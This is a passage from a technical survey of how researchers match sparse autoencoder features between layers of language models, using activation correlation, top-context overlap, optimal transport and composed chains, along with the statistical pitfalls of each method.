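| | Earlier fires | Later fires | Both fire | Jaccard | Necessity | Sufficiency | On/off correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specialising | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In the first case, the features agree on most tokens, and Jaccard (800 out of 1,200) is lower than the other measures only because its denominator includes the tokens where just one of the two features fires. In the second case, the later feature fires on a fifth of the tokens where the earlier one fires, and nowhere else. A specialising feature produces this pattern, as when a general panic feature at layer 5 is followed by a feature for financial panics at layer 6.

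For features that fire rarely, the on/off correlation is very nearly

$$r \approx \frac{n_{uv}}{\sqrt{n_u n_v}} = \sqrt{\text{necessity}\times\text{sufficiency}},$$

which gives $\sqrt{1.0 \times 0.2} \approx 0.45$ for the specialising pair. Two equally common features that overlap on 45% of their firings would get the same value. Pearson and Jaccard are both symmetric, so neither can show which of two features is the broader one. Necessity and sufficiency can.

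### Specialising, merging and combining

Balcells and colleagues found cases of specialisation in GPT-2 small by grouping features with high necessity. Feature 24349 at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while feature 8314 at layer 4 fires mainly on "evidence" in court. Their short summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes the later features in this group as detecting "evidence" in mutually exclusive contexts.

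The reverse pattern, high sufficiency with low necessity, occurs when a later feature fires wherever an earlier one does and in other places too. Two layer-0 features fire on "Life" in the names of organisations and in terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either fires, a layer-1 feature for "Life" almost always fires too, with sufficiency of at least 0.999 for both. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an OR gate.

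The Estonia feature described above resembles an AND gate because two earlier features have very high necessity for it. If each has a necessity of 0.99, both must be active on at least 98% of the later feature's firings. This lower bound drops with each additional feature of the same necessity, reaching 90% for ten features.

Droste and colleagues score combinations more directly. For an earlier stream feature $s$, a feature $m$ of the MLP's output and a later stream feature $v$, they compute

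$$\frac{E[v \mid s,m] - E[v\mid s] - E[v\mid m] + E[v]}{\text{sd}(v)},$$

where $E[v \mid s,m]$ is the mean activation of $v$ on tokens where both $s$ and $m$ fire. The score is zero if the increases in $v$ that go with $s$ and with $m$ simply add up. It is positive if $v$ is more active than that when the two occur together. Subtracting the separate averages also keeps a combination from ranking highly just because its members are common.

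A broad feature at one layer and a narrower one nested within it at the next do not necessarily mean that the feature specialised between the layers, because nesting also occurs inside a single dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examined one SAE with 131,072 features, trained on vectors from a text-embedding model. From its activations alone, they extracted 114,762 pairs of a broad parent and a narrower child, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each have a general panic feature and a financial-panic feature. Pairing the general feature at layer 5 with the financial one at layer 6 gives a necessity near 1 and a low sufficiency, even though neither feature changed between the layers. Before calling a feature specialised, a researcher should search the earlier layer for the narrow feature and the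 later layer for the broad one.

### Every adjacent pair in GPT-2 small

In 2024 Balcells and colleagues computed all four measures for every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, over 6 billion feature pairs across 11 pairs of layers. They used 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Storing every activation would have meant keeping about 3 trillion numbers, so they processed the text in batches of 4,096 tokens and kept only running totals, such as counts, sums and sums of squares.

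Maximum activation varies widely between features, so a single threshold for "active" would suit some features but be too high for others to ever reach. Balcells and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 20% of each feature's own maximum. They used this threshold only for the three on/off measures.

An experimenter chose the Pearson correlation above which two features count as the same. Starting with a cutoff of 0.5, the experimenter looked at random pairs with correlations near that value, along with automatic descriptions of the features, and judged whether the two meanings were equivalent. The experimenter then raised or lowered the cutoff based on that judgement, as in a binary search, until it settled at about 0.95. The cutoff therefore depends on one person's judgement of descriptions that were often wrong.

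The researchers counted a feature as passed on if it correlated at 0.95 or above with at least one feature in the next layer, and as disappearing if it did not. They counted it as appearing if it had no such match in the previous layer. By this rule, more than half of the features disappeared at each layer, and 80% in the later ones, with similar shares appearing. The researchers suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses and then drops.

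The cutoff is severe. When a later feature fires on a subset of an earlier one's tokens, the on/off correlation is about $\sqrt{n_v/n_u}$, so reaching 0.95 requires it to keep at least 90% of the firings. A feature that lost a fifth of its contexts would score 0.89 and count as one disappearance and one appearance. (Graded activations can soften this if the lost firings were weak.)

The number of matches depends heavily on the correlation cutoff. At a cutoff of 1, almost no feature has a match in a later layer, while at 0.2 or below, many have more than ten each. Some pairs between these extremes are hard to classify. For example, a layer-8 feature for long number sequences and a layer-9 feature for phone numbers correlate at 0.82, so they would count as linked at a cutoff of 0.7 but not at the cutoff of 0.95.

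Later work has mostly used lower cutoffs. *Features have life history. And we should care* accepts matches between training checkpoints from a correlation of 0.5. Peng and colleagues used 0.7 to compare SAEs of different sizes on the same text embeddings, from two embedding models. By Pearson correlation, 59.7% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs for one embedding model, and 66.4% did for the other. By decoder cosine, the figures were 72.6% and 69.4%. A cutoff of 0.7 can therefore give different counts for the two measures even without a change of layer. Because the SAEs all described the same vectors, we can't infer from these figures how many features should persist from one layer to the next.

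The GPT-2 study also uses "disappeared" in two senses. In the shares above, a feature counts as disappeared even if its best correlation was 0.9. But when the study looked for disappeared features in the next layer's reconstruction error, it checked only those whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in that layer. A feature with a best correlation of 0.9 would normally have a necessity of around 0.8 or higher, so the check left it out. The lack of any trace in the error is therefore little evidence about such borderline cases.

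### Rare features and unstable estimates

SAE features fire on few tokens, and pairs of features fire together on even fewer. Between layers 4 and 5, Balcells and colleagues found that 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% did. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but some involve features too rare for the corpus to show whether they are related.

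Suppose the earlier feature fires on ten tokens and the later feature fires on eight of those. The estimated sufficiency is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.94. With 800 joint firings out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 0.77–0.82. These intervals are optimistic because they treat tokens as independent. If all ten firings come from one article, the effective sample size is closer to one.

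Choosing the best partner out of thousands makes the problem worse. If a feature fires on only one token in the corpus, any other feature that fires only on that token gets a perfect score on all four measures. *SharedSAE* requires both features to fire at least ten times before it pairs them, which removes the worst cases but still allows wide intervals. Reporting $n_{uv}$ next to each correlation would let readers judge how reliable it is.

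To show that 10 million tokens were enough, Balcells and colleagues recomputed the Pearson correlations with 100 million and found a mean absolute difference of 0.00019. But most of the billions of feature pairs have correlations near zero in both runs, so the mean would stay tiny even if the correlations of rare, closely matched features changed a lot. A more useful test would compare the two runs only for pairs with correlations above 0.5, grouped by how often the features fire.

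### Common features and chance overlap

Features that fire very often cause the opposite trouble. If the earlier feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the later one on a fraction $q$, and the two are independent, they fire together on a fraction $pq$. Their expected scores are then roughly

$$\text{necessity} = p, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = q, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}, \qquad r = 0.$$

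Two independent features that each fire on half of all tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$. If each fires on one token in a thousand, the expected value is 0.0005. An earlier feature that fires on 90% of tokens has a necessity of about 0.9 even for unrelated later features. Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency therefore need a chance level for each pair of features, computed from their firing rates or by shuffling one feature's activations across tokens.

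*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when features from two models are compared without a control. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through Pythia-70m and Mamba-130m, a language model that replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size. They counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they took the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity. These best scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.411. The researchers called a feature aligned if its score was above 0.35. All but three features met this threshold, and they concluded that the two models' features had almost entirely converged.

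A Jaccard of 0.35 is modest. Two equally common features with that score share just over half of their firings. The narrow range of scores could also arise without any alignment. If a feature is active on nearly every token, any other feature's Jaccard with it is close to that other feature's firing rate. If most Mamba features fired on 35–40% of tokens, a single Pythia feature that was almost always active would give them all scores in that range. Firing rates and scores for random pairs would show whether this happened. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no null distribution and based their categories on the observed scores.

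### The same token by unrelated routes

Two features can correlate almost perfectly even when neither causes the other to fire. This is clearest when the features come from different models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between separate models, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, by pairing each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. No signal passes between the models, so any real correlation arises because both features respond to the same text.

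Lan and colleagues also dropped matched pairs whose strongest activations fell on padding, end-of-text markers, spaces, line breaks or punctuation, since these seemed to be bad pairings and greatly lowered the measured similarity between the models' feature spaces. Of the remaining pairs, they kept only those whose features shared at least one keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens.

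Within a single model, the earlier feature may well contribute to the later one. Balcells and colleagues consider this more plausible than two unrelated mechanisms, and their ablations found a weak relation between correlation and causal effect. But for a feature tied to one word, the word itself is an obvious common cause. Writing $\tau$ for the token's identity, we can split the covariance (the numerator of $r$, up to a constant) into two parts:

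$$\operatorname{cov}(u,v) = \operatorname{cov}\bigl(E[u\mid\tau],\,E[v\mid\tau]\bigr) + E\bigl[\operatorname{cov}(u,v\mid\tau)\bigr].$$

The covariance between two features' activations has two parts, one from responding more strongly to the same words and one from varying together across occurrences of the same word. If two "panic" features respond equally to every "panic", the whole covariance is in the first part, and the word's embedding could account for it. If both respond strongly to "bank panic" and weakly to "don't panic", the second part is positive too, so they share some information about context. That is better evidence for a link, though the later layer could still have computed this information independently of the earlier feature.

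### A few extreme activations

Pearson correlation multiplies deviations together, so one very large joint activation can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Imagine two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens with an activation of 1, never on the same token, and that both reach 100 on one further token. Over a million tokens their correlation is about

$$\frac{100^2}{1{,}000 + 100^2} \approx 0.91,$$

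although they disagree on 2,000 of the 2,001 tokens where either fires. Jaccard would be 0.0005 if any activation above zero counted as active. Under the rule of 20% of the maximum, only the extreme token counts, and Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency all come out at 1.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few token positions. They can place up to 99.9% of the activations' variance along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the beginning-of-sequence token, and Delisle and Tan found 62 SAE features that fire almost exclusively there.

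That study examined how researchers evaluate SAEs and did not correlate features between layers, but its findings imply a problem for tracing. The first position in a passage cannot attend to any other token, so its activations are the same in every passage that begins with the same marker. Two features from different layers that fire only at that position will therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, regardless of what they contribute to the reconstruction. With 62 such features at each layer, 3,844 pairs would look like perfect links.

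Leaving out the first position is a sensible precaution, but it isn't always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Recomputing $r$ without the few tokens that contribute most to the numerator shows whether a link depends on them.

### Choice of threshold and corpus

Weak activations raise a subtler problem than extreme ones. Suppose the panic features at layers 5 and 6 both fire at full strength on 1,000 occurrences of "panic", and the later one also fires at a tenth of its strength on 3,000 occurrences of "alarm" and "dread". Jaccard is $1{,}000/4{,}000 = 0.25$ if every activation above zero counts, but 1 under the 20% rule, which excludes the weak ones. Pearson is 0.985, above the strict cutoff of 0.95. Whether the two count as the same feature depends on whether the weak activations are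 meaningful. Reporting Jaccard at two or three thresholds would at least show how much the result depends on the threshold.

A relative threshold also depends on the text sampled. One unusually strong activation in a larger corpus raises a feature's maximum, and therefore its threshold, so many of its ordinary activations can stop counting as firing.

Pearson correlation also depends on the mix of text, because it is calculated from two features' activations on a particular corpus. In programming languages such as Go and Rust, "panic" is a command that stops a program. If a layer-5 feature fires on every use of the word and its partner at layer 6 fires only on the emotional and financial uses, their activations will correlate almost perfectly on news articles and poorly on source code. Peng and colleagues therefore define their correlations over a specified distribution of text. Researchers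 who find a link on one corpus should either confirm it on a second corpus of a different kind or state which kind of text their claim covers.

### Does firing agree with decoder cosine?

Within a single layer, features with similar decoder directions tend to fire on the same tokens, so comparing the weights alone is nearly enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two SAEs trained on the layer-8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and the other with 1,536. They plotted the similarity of features' activations against their decoder cosine. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, $R^2$ was 0.87, which means a correlation of about 0.93 if the fit is a straight line. Two features with a cosine of 0.99, for example, responded strongly to the same inputs.

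This result covers only pairs that already have a fairly high cosine, so it doesn't show how many features fire together while writing different directions. Both dictionaries were also very small. An SAE for GPT-2 small often has 24,576 features, with many more near-duplicates to tell apart.

Decoder cosine and joint firing agree for two SAEs on the same layer because both SAEs receive the same vector for every token. If both reconstruct a certain part of that vector with nearly the same decoder direction, their encoders have to respond to the same content for the reconstructions to work. SAEs on neighbouring layers receive different vectors. The layer in between may strengthen a signal for only some tokens or, as described earlier, rewrite it in a new direction, and either change can make the two measures disagree.

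Researchers who have tried both measures between layers disagree about how much this matters. Balcells and colleagues briefly tested decoder cosine on GPT-2 small and dropped it as unpromising. Laptev and colleagues call similarity of direction a good proxy for activation correlation, based on their joint-firing test in Gemma 2 2B. That test recorded whether matched features were active on the same token but didn't compute correlations between their activations, so there is no $R^2$ to compare with the same-layer one.

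Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that cosine similarity is unreliable between layers because each decoder learns to reconstruct a different distribution of vectors. They had a language model caption the features in 100 matched pairs, using the tokens that activated each feature, then judge whether the two captions in each pair meant the same thing. In GPT-2, the captions had the same meaning for 66% of cosine matches between layers 5 and 6, and for 20% between layers 5 and 11.

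Their own method compares the model's hidden states at the tokens where each feature fires most strongly. It scored 68% and 23% on the same two tests, so most of the decline in GPT-2 cannot come from cosine itself. Fewer features may have a counterpart six layers later, regardless of the measure. In Gemma 2 2B the gap was far wider, with 59% for their method and 20% for cosine between layers 12 and 13. Those SAEs, however, describe MLP outputs. One MLP's output does not include the previous one's, so there is less reason to expect matching directions than in the residual stream, which accumulates them.

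When the two measures disagree about a proposed link, what to check next depends on which one is high. If correlation is high and cosine is low, the layer may have rewritten the signal in a new direction, or the two features may be responding separately to the same word. Checking whether their activations also agree among occurrences of a single word helps to distinguish these cases. If cosine is high and correlation is low, the encoders are the likely cause, as with the silent matches in Bal's audit. Comparing the later encoder's scores before the threshold or TopK rule is applied shows whether the signal is still there.

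## Top-context overlap: comparing the passages that excite features most

Top-context overlap compares features using only the contexts on which each fires most strongly, whereas activation correlation uses every token in a corpus. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading its top contexts, so the measure quantifies a comparison they often make by eye.

To compute it for the panic features at layers 5 and 6, a researcher runs the same text through the model and records both features' activations. The next step is to rank all the contexts by the earlier feature's activation and keep the top $K$, which gives a set $T_i$. Ranking them by the later feature's activation gives a second set, $T'_j$. The overlap is the number of contexts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

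$$O_{ij} = \frac{|T_i \cap T'_j|}{|T_i \cup T'_j|} = \frac{s}{2K-s},$$

where $s$ is the number of shared contexts. If the panic features share 60 of their top 100, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Dividing by $K$ instead would give 0.60, so a score means little without its formula.

### Choices that change the score

A large $K$ can inflate the overlap between rare features. A feature that fires on only 40 contexts cannot fill a list of 100. If the software fills the other 60 places with zero-activation contexts in corpus order, two unrelated features like this can share the same 60 fillers and get an overlap of 0.43. Each list should therefore stop where the activation reaches zero.

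A context can be a single token or a whole passage. Suppose one feature fires on "panic" in "the bank panic of 1907" and another fires on the "of" that follows. Their lists of top contexts have nothing in common at the token level but may be identical at the passage level. Passages are the better unit when attention moves information to a later token. But unrelated features can also fire at different points in the same passage, especially if it is long.

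Repeated text can inflate the score. If a software licence occurs 300 times in the corpus, its copies can fill both lists, and two features that respond to different words in it may appear closely related because of a single passage. Removing near-identical passages before ranking avoids this.

Ties matter most in the earliest layers. Some models add no position information to their embeddings, so before the first layer the residual stream is the same at every occurrence of "panic". A feature fires equally on all of them, and its top 100 passages depend only on how the software breaks ties. Both lists must also come from the same text, because two samples with no passages in common would give an overlap of zero even for a feature compared with itself.

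### Chance overlap and shared words

Two lists of $K$ contexts drawn at random from $N$ have $K^2/N$ contexts in common on average. With $K = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, the average is 0.01, so even one shared context looks like good evidence of a link between the two features.

This baseline is far too low for features tied to one word. Suppose both panic features fire only on "panic", which occurs in 2,000 contexts, and their strengths on those contexts are unrelated. Both top-100 lists then come from the same 2,000 contexts, so they share $100^2/2{,}000 = 5$ on average. About one such pair in forty would share ten or more, even if the features had only the word in common.

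Rarer words raise the overlap further. With 200 occurrences, the two lists share about 50 contexts, an overlap of 0.33, and with 100 occurrences they are identical. A random control feature therefore needs a trigger word about as common as the real feature's, or preferably the same word.

Larger dictionaries probably make the problem worse. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested a model by feeding it each token in its vocabulary alone, after a beginning-of-sequence marker, and recording which features activated strongly. In larger SAEs, fewer tokens activated each feature. Features that seem to have a broader meaning may also depend on a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined candidate reasoning features, including some from Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, and found that individual tokens or short-range context explained the vast majority of them.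 Two such features could have similar top passages because the same few words activate both.

Features that share a trigger word also don't necessarily share a role. Cho and colleagues took two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, paired 474 features by the token that triggers them, and compared the features' causal importance. Importance agreed in 93% of the pairs for code and maths tokens such as "operatorname", but in only 29% for function words. Function words are so common that several features can jointly represent one, and SAEs can differ in how they divide that representation among features.

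### Agreement at the top, disagreement below

If the earlier feature fires on one token in a thousand, it fires 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, so its top 100 contexts make up 1% of its firings. Suppose the later feature fires only on the 200 tokens where the earlier one is strongest, in the same order of strength. The top-100 overlap is 1, although the sufficiency is 0.02.

A feature's strongest activations are also often more coherent than the rest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples. One feature's top contexts were about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seemed to be about international conflict in general. Another's top contexts were about the Space Shuttle, but at lower strengths it also fired on "shuttle" outside any space context and on "enterprise" in a passage about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A feature at the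 next layer that fired only on spacecraft could still have exactly the same top contexts as this one.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes a warning from researchers at Anthropic that some unrelated meanings "may be hiding in low activations". One can check for this by dividing the earlier feature's firings into quarters by strength, sampling contexts from each quarter and counting how often the later feature fires on them. Ronge and colleagues also found it hard to tell thematically similar features apart in Llama 3.1, so several features at the later layer may have nearly the same top contexts as the one under study. Reporting the second-best overlap alongside the best would show whether this is so.

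The measure can also miss a close match. Suppose both panic features fire on the same 10,000 tokens out of 10 million, and their activations average 10 and vary randomly and independently by about 0.5. Their Pearson correlation is above 0.99. But which tokens reach each feature's top 100 depends on the random variation, so the two lists share only one context on average. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence against a link when a feature's activations are all of similar strength.

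Two features with identical lists of top contexts may still do different things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder with the embeddings of input tokens, and its decoder direction with the vectors that turn the final residual stream into predictions. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoders matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions matched a coherent group of predicted tokens. By the final layer, more than half of the decoder directions did, while coherent encoders had become rare after the first third of the model. A late feature that predicts "panic" would fire just before the word, and an early feature that recognises "panic" would fire on it, so the two could have much the same top contexts when compared by passage.

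### Comparing written descriptions

A looser version of the measure compares descriptions of the top contexts, usually written by a language model. It can match features that respond to the same idea in different passages. Balagansky and colleagues used it to grade the matches from SAE Match as the same (3 points), possibly the same (2) or different (1). GPT-4o had written the descriptions, which are available on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to grade the matches because it was faster and its ratings hardly differed from GPT-4o's.

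In the worked examples included in the judge's instructions, a description about data labelling scored 3 against one about labels and identifiers in structured formats. It scored 2 against one about scientific observation and measurement because both involve technical vocabulary. The middle grade of 2 therefore covers pairs with very little in common, so an average score is hard to interpret without the score for randomly paired descriptions.

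Balagansky and colleagues matched features at layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 with those at each later layer. The average rating fell gradually as the layers got further apart but remained significant for about five layers. In the first ten layers, the judge rated almost no matched pair from adjacent layers as the same, yet matched features still sometimes fired together. The researchers suggest that early features may have several unrelated meanings, which would make them hard to judge from a short description. Some apparent mismatches may therefore be due to the descriptions.

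Other researchers use a finer scale. In *Position* (2025), which argues for more consistent features across SAEs, a GPT model scores the descriptions of matched features out of ten. But a finer scale doesn't help when a description is wrong. Balcells and colleagues found three such cases in GPT-2 small, in pairs whose activations correlated above 0.99:

| Layers | GPT-3.5's description of the earlier feature | What it actually fires on | GPT-3.5's description of the later feature | Pearson correlation |
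|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Padding or cushioning | "pad" and "pads" | Objects with flat surfaces | 0.991 |
| 0 and 1 | A geographical location, possibly a country or region | "ria" | The term "ria" | 0.992 |
| 3 and 4 | Names followed by a country or position | "aur" | The word "aur" | 0.998 |

A judge that saw only these descriptions would probably reject all three links. It could also wrongly accept a link. Balcells and colleagues also list a layer-10 feature for "technology-related terms and concepts" and a layer-11 feature for terms related to digital technologies, tools and platforms. A judge might well accept this pair, although the correlation is only 0.21. When two features are closely correlated but their descriptions don't match, Balcells and colleagues propose using the mismatch to find faulty descriptions, since one feature can show what the other fires on.

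Researchers can also test a description by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two Neuronpedia descriptions that failed this test. A feature described as responding to web development instructions actually responded to the Dart programming language, and one described as responding to third-person singular verbs actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

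Many descriptions are never tested this way. *SAGE* (2025) criticizes methods that write a description in one pass for skipping this test and for missing features with several distinct triggers. It instead uses an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them on the SAE and revises them. *DECODE* (2026) points out that no correct description exists to compare the results with. Some features activate on examples with no coherent pattern, so fluent descriptions of two such features may match by accident.

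Even an accurate description of a feature's top contexts may poorly predict its effect on the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studied features whose top contexts were statements by an AI about its own nature and limits. Adding these features' directions to the residual stream could produce text in a different style, with a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B-it.

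### Optimal transport between top contexts

Exact overlap doesn't count nearly identical passages as matches, and descriptions written by a language model introduce that model's mistakes. Cao and colleagues instead match features by how close their top contexts are in the activation space of the model being studied. Their method uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

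The method keeps up to 500 of each feature's most strongly activating tokens and gives each token $p$ a weight equal to its share of the total activation:

$$w_p = \frac{a_p}{\sum_s a_s}.$$

The weights add up to 1 and, like Pearson correlation, don't depend on the scale of the activations.

The method then places the tokens in a common space. To find the layer-5 counterpart of a layer-6 feature, it represents every token, including those from the layer-5 feature's list, by the model's activation vector at layer 6. This is possible because both layers process the same tokens, and it requires neither a fitted map nor the decoder directions.

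Each feature is now a weighted cloud of points. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much weight $\pi_{pq}$ to move from point $p$ in one cloud to point $q$ in the other. The distance between the features is the cost of the cheapest plan,

$$D_{ij} = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\lVert z_p - z'_q\rVert, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = w'_q,$$

where $z_p$ and $z'_q$ are the activation vectors. The two constraints ensure that the plan moves all of the first cloud's weight and reproduces the second cloud exactly.

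Suppose the layer-6 panic feature has a weight of 0.7 on "the bank panic of 1907" and 0.3 on "don't panic". A layer-5 candidate has 0.6 on "the stock market panic" and 0.4 on "no need to panic". Let the distances be:

| | "the stock market panic" | "no need to panic" |
|---|---|---|
| "the bank panic of 1907" | 1 | 4 |
| "don't panic" | 5 | 2 |

The optimal plan moves 0.6 between the two financial passages and 0.3 between the two reassuring ones. The remaining 0.1 must move from "the bank panic of 1907" to "no need to panic". The total is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$. The top-context overlap of the same two features is zero.

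Solving this problem for every pair of features would be slow, so Cao and colleagues first reduce each cloud to its weighted average, or centroid, and keep the 25 candidates with the nearest centroids. They then approximate the transport cost for only those candidates, using the fast Sinkhorn algorithm. They prove that if each estimated distance is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the chosen match is correct as long as the true runner-up is more than $2\epsilon$ farther away than the true best match. A match with a narrow lead over the runner-up is therefore less reliable.

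The activation vectors contain everything the layer represents about a token, including content irrelevant to the feature. Two features that fire on the same tokens with the same relative strengths have a distance of zero, even if they write unrelated directions. Two features for the same word will also tend to have similar clouds, so a shared trigger word can still make the distance misleading, even though optimal transport doesn't require exact overlap. The researchers also note that straight-line distance may not suit the geometry of the model's representations.

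### Results on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B

The caption test described earlier covered three pairs of layers in each model. For GPT-2, Cao and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs on the residual stream, and for Gemma 2 2B they used JumpReLU SAEs on the MLP outputs. Every method had to match the same 100 features for each pair of layers. The language model gpt-oss-120b served as the judge, and the researchers ran the evaluation five times. These are the average percentages of matches that the judge called similar:

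| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the advantage over cosine is too small to be convincing. The five runs measure how much the judge's ratings vary. The choice of 100 features adds a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points to a score of 68%. In a later experiment, the same method scored 72.2% on the same features with the same 500-token lists, a bigger change than the gap between the two methods.

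Most of the benefit seems to come from placing the tokens in a common space, because comparing centroids alone did nearly as well as full transport. Centroid comparison scored 66.4% for GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, 55.2% for Gemma's layers 12 and 13, and 39.6% for Gemma's layers 12 and 25, where it was better than full transport. With only the strongest token for each feature, the score for Gemma's layers 12 and 13 was 37.6%. Using 16 tokens raised it to 61.0%, slightly above the 59.2% for 500 tokens in the same experiment.

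The judge's ratings may be biased towards optimal transport, because the judge's captions come from the activating tokens that this method compares, whereas decoder cosine doesn't use those tokens. A second test replaced features with their matches and measured how much of the target layer's variance the reconstruction explained. The methods scored almost the same. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, optimal transport and cosine both explained 98.66%. Matches chosen by attribution patching, which estimates how much one feature contributes to another, explained 98.63%, although the judge rated only 8.6% of those matches as similar.

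Human ratings provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a language model. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. A feature that fires whenever the first digit is 5, for example, has a clear meaning even without a caption. Ten volunteers compared the matches for 100 features without knowing which method had produced them, and rated those from optimal transport substantially higher. All of these features came from the same MLP at layer 19, so the test shows that the method can separate similar meanings, but not that it can do so between layers.

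## Joining matches into a chain across many layers

To follow a feature through many layers, researchers match features between adjacent layers and then compose the matches. Suppose the panic feature (4102 at layer 5) matches feature 11730 at layer 6, which in turn matches feature 880 at layer 7. The chain takes 880 as the continuation of 4102, although nobody has compared those two directly. If $m_\ell(i)$ is the partner that feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ receives at layer $\ell+1$, the chain from layer $a$ to layer $b$ is

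$$m_{a\to b} = m_{b-1}\circ\cdots\circ m_{a+1}\circ m_a .$$

With one-to-one matching, each $m_\ell$ is a permutation matrix, and multiplying the matrices composes the links. Balagansky and colleagues treat the product as an approximation to the permutation they would get by matching the two distant layers directly, and they expected the approximation to get worse with distance. A recurring lineage is a chain whose links all hold over several successive layers.

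### Going forward and going backward

A forward chain moves from each feature to the most similar one at the next layer, and a backward chain moves to the most similar one at the previous layer. The two can link different features even when they use the same similarity scores. Suppose the layer-5 panic feature has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a general panic feature at layer 6 and 0.7 with a feature for financial panics. A forward chain from the layer-5 feature goes to the general feature and leaves out the financial one. A backward chain from the financial feature goes to the layer-5 panic feature if no other layer-5 feature is more similar to it.

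Backward matching gives each later feature only one ancestor, so it can reveal splits, where several later features share an ancestor, but not merges. Forward matching can reveal merges but not splits.

Chains also converge by chance, so convergence alone is weak evidence that features have merged. If each of 16,384 features were matched at random to a feature at the next layer, only about 63% of the features at that layer would have a chain leading to them. Chains that meet never separate, so after ten such steps the 16,384 chains would end at about 2,600 features.

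Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-12 feature in Gemma 2 2B, described as "mentions of London and its associated contexts", back through earlier layers. The chain changed subject, running through features about fashion in the first half of the model. Other researchers had already found that adding a large amount of the London feature's direction made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the feature contains the meaning of its ancestors. The steering result gives this chain some outside support. Matching alone could have picked the fashion features as the best of a poor set of candidates, because the rule returns a match even when a feature has no real ancestor.

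### When to leave a feature unmatched

One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, but Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match. In one test, they rebuilt the next layer's activations using the later SAE's decoder directions for the closest matches and the original directions for all other features. The reconstruction generally explained more variance when they set a stricter threshold for matches, which suggests that many of the weaker matches were worse than no match.

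*Features have life history. And we should care* matches features between training checkpoints by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, then discarding every pair with a correlation below 0.5. It counts an unmatched feature from the earlier checkpoint as dead and an unmatched feature from the later one as born. A lineage is the longest unbroken chain of accepted matches.

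Discarding weak pairs after matching can still leave a feature without its best partner. In the earlier example, feature A has cosines of 0.9 with X and 0.6 with Y, and feature B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. One-to-one matching pairs A with Y and B with X. A cutoff of 0.7 then removes A's match, although A and X are the closest pair. If the assignment can instead leave an earlier-layer feature unmatched and count that as a score of 0.7, the best solution pairs A with X and leaves B unmatched, for a total of 1.6.

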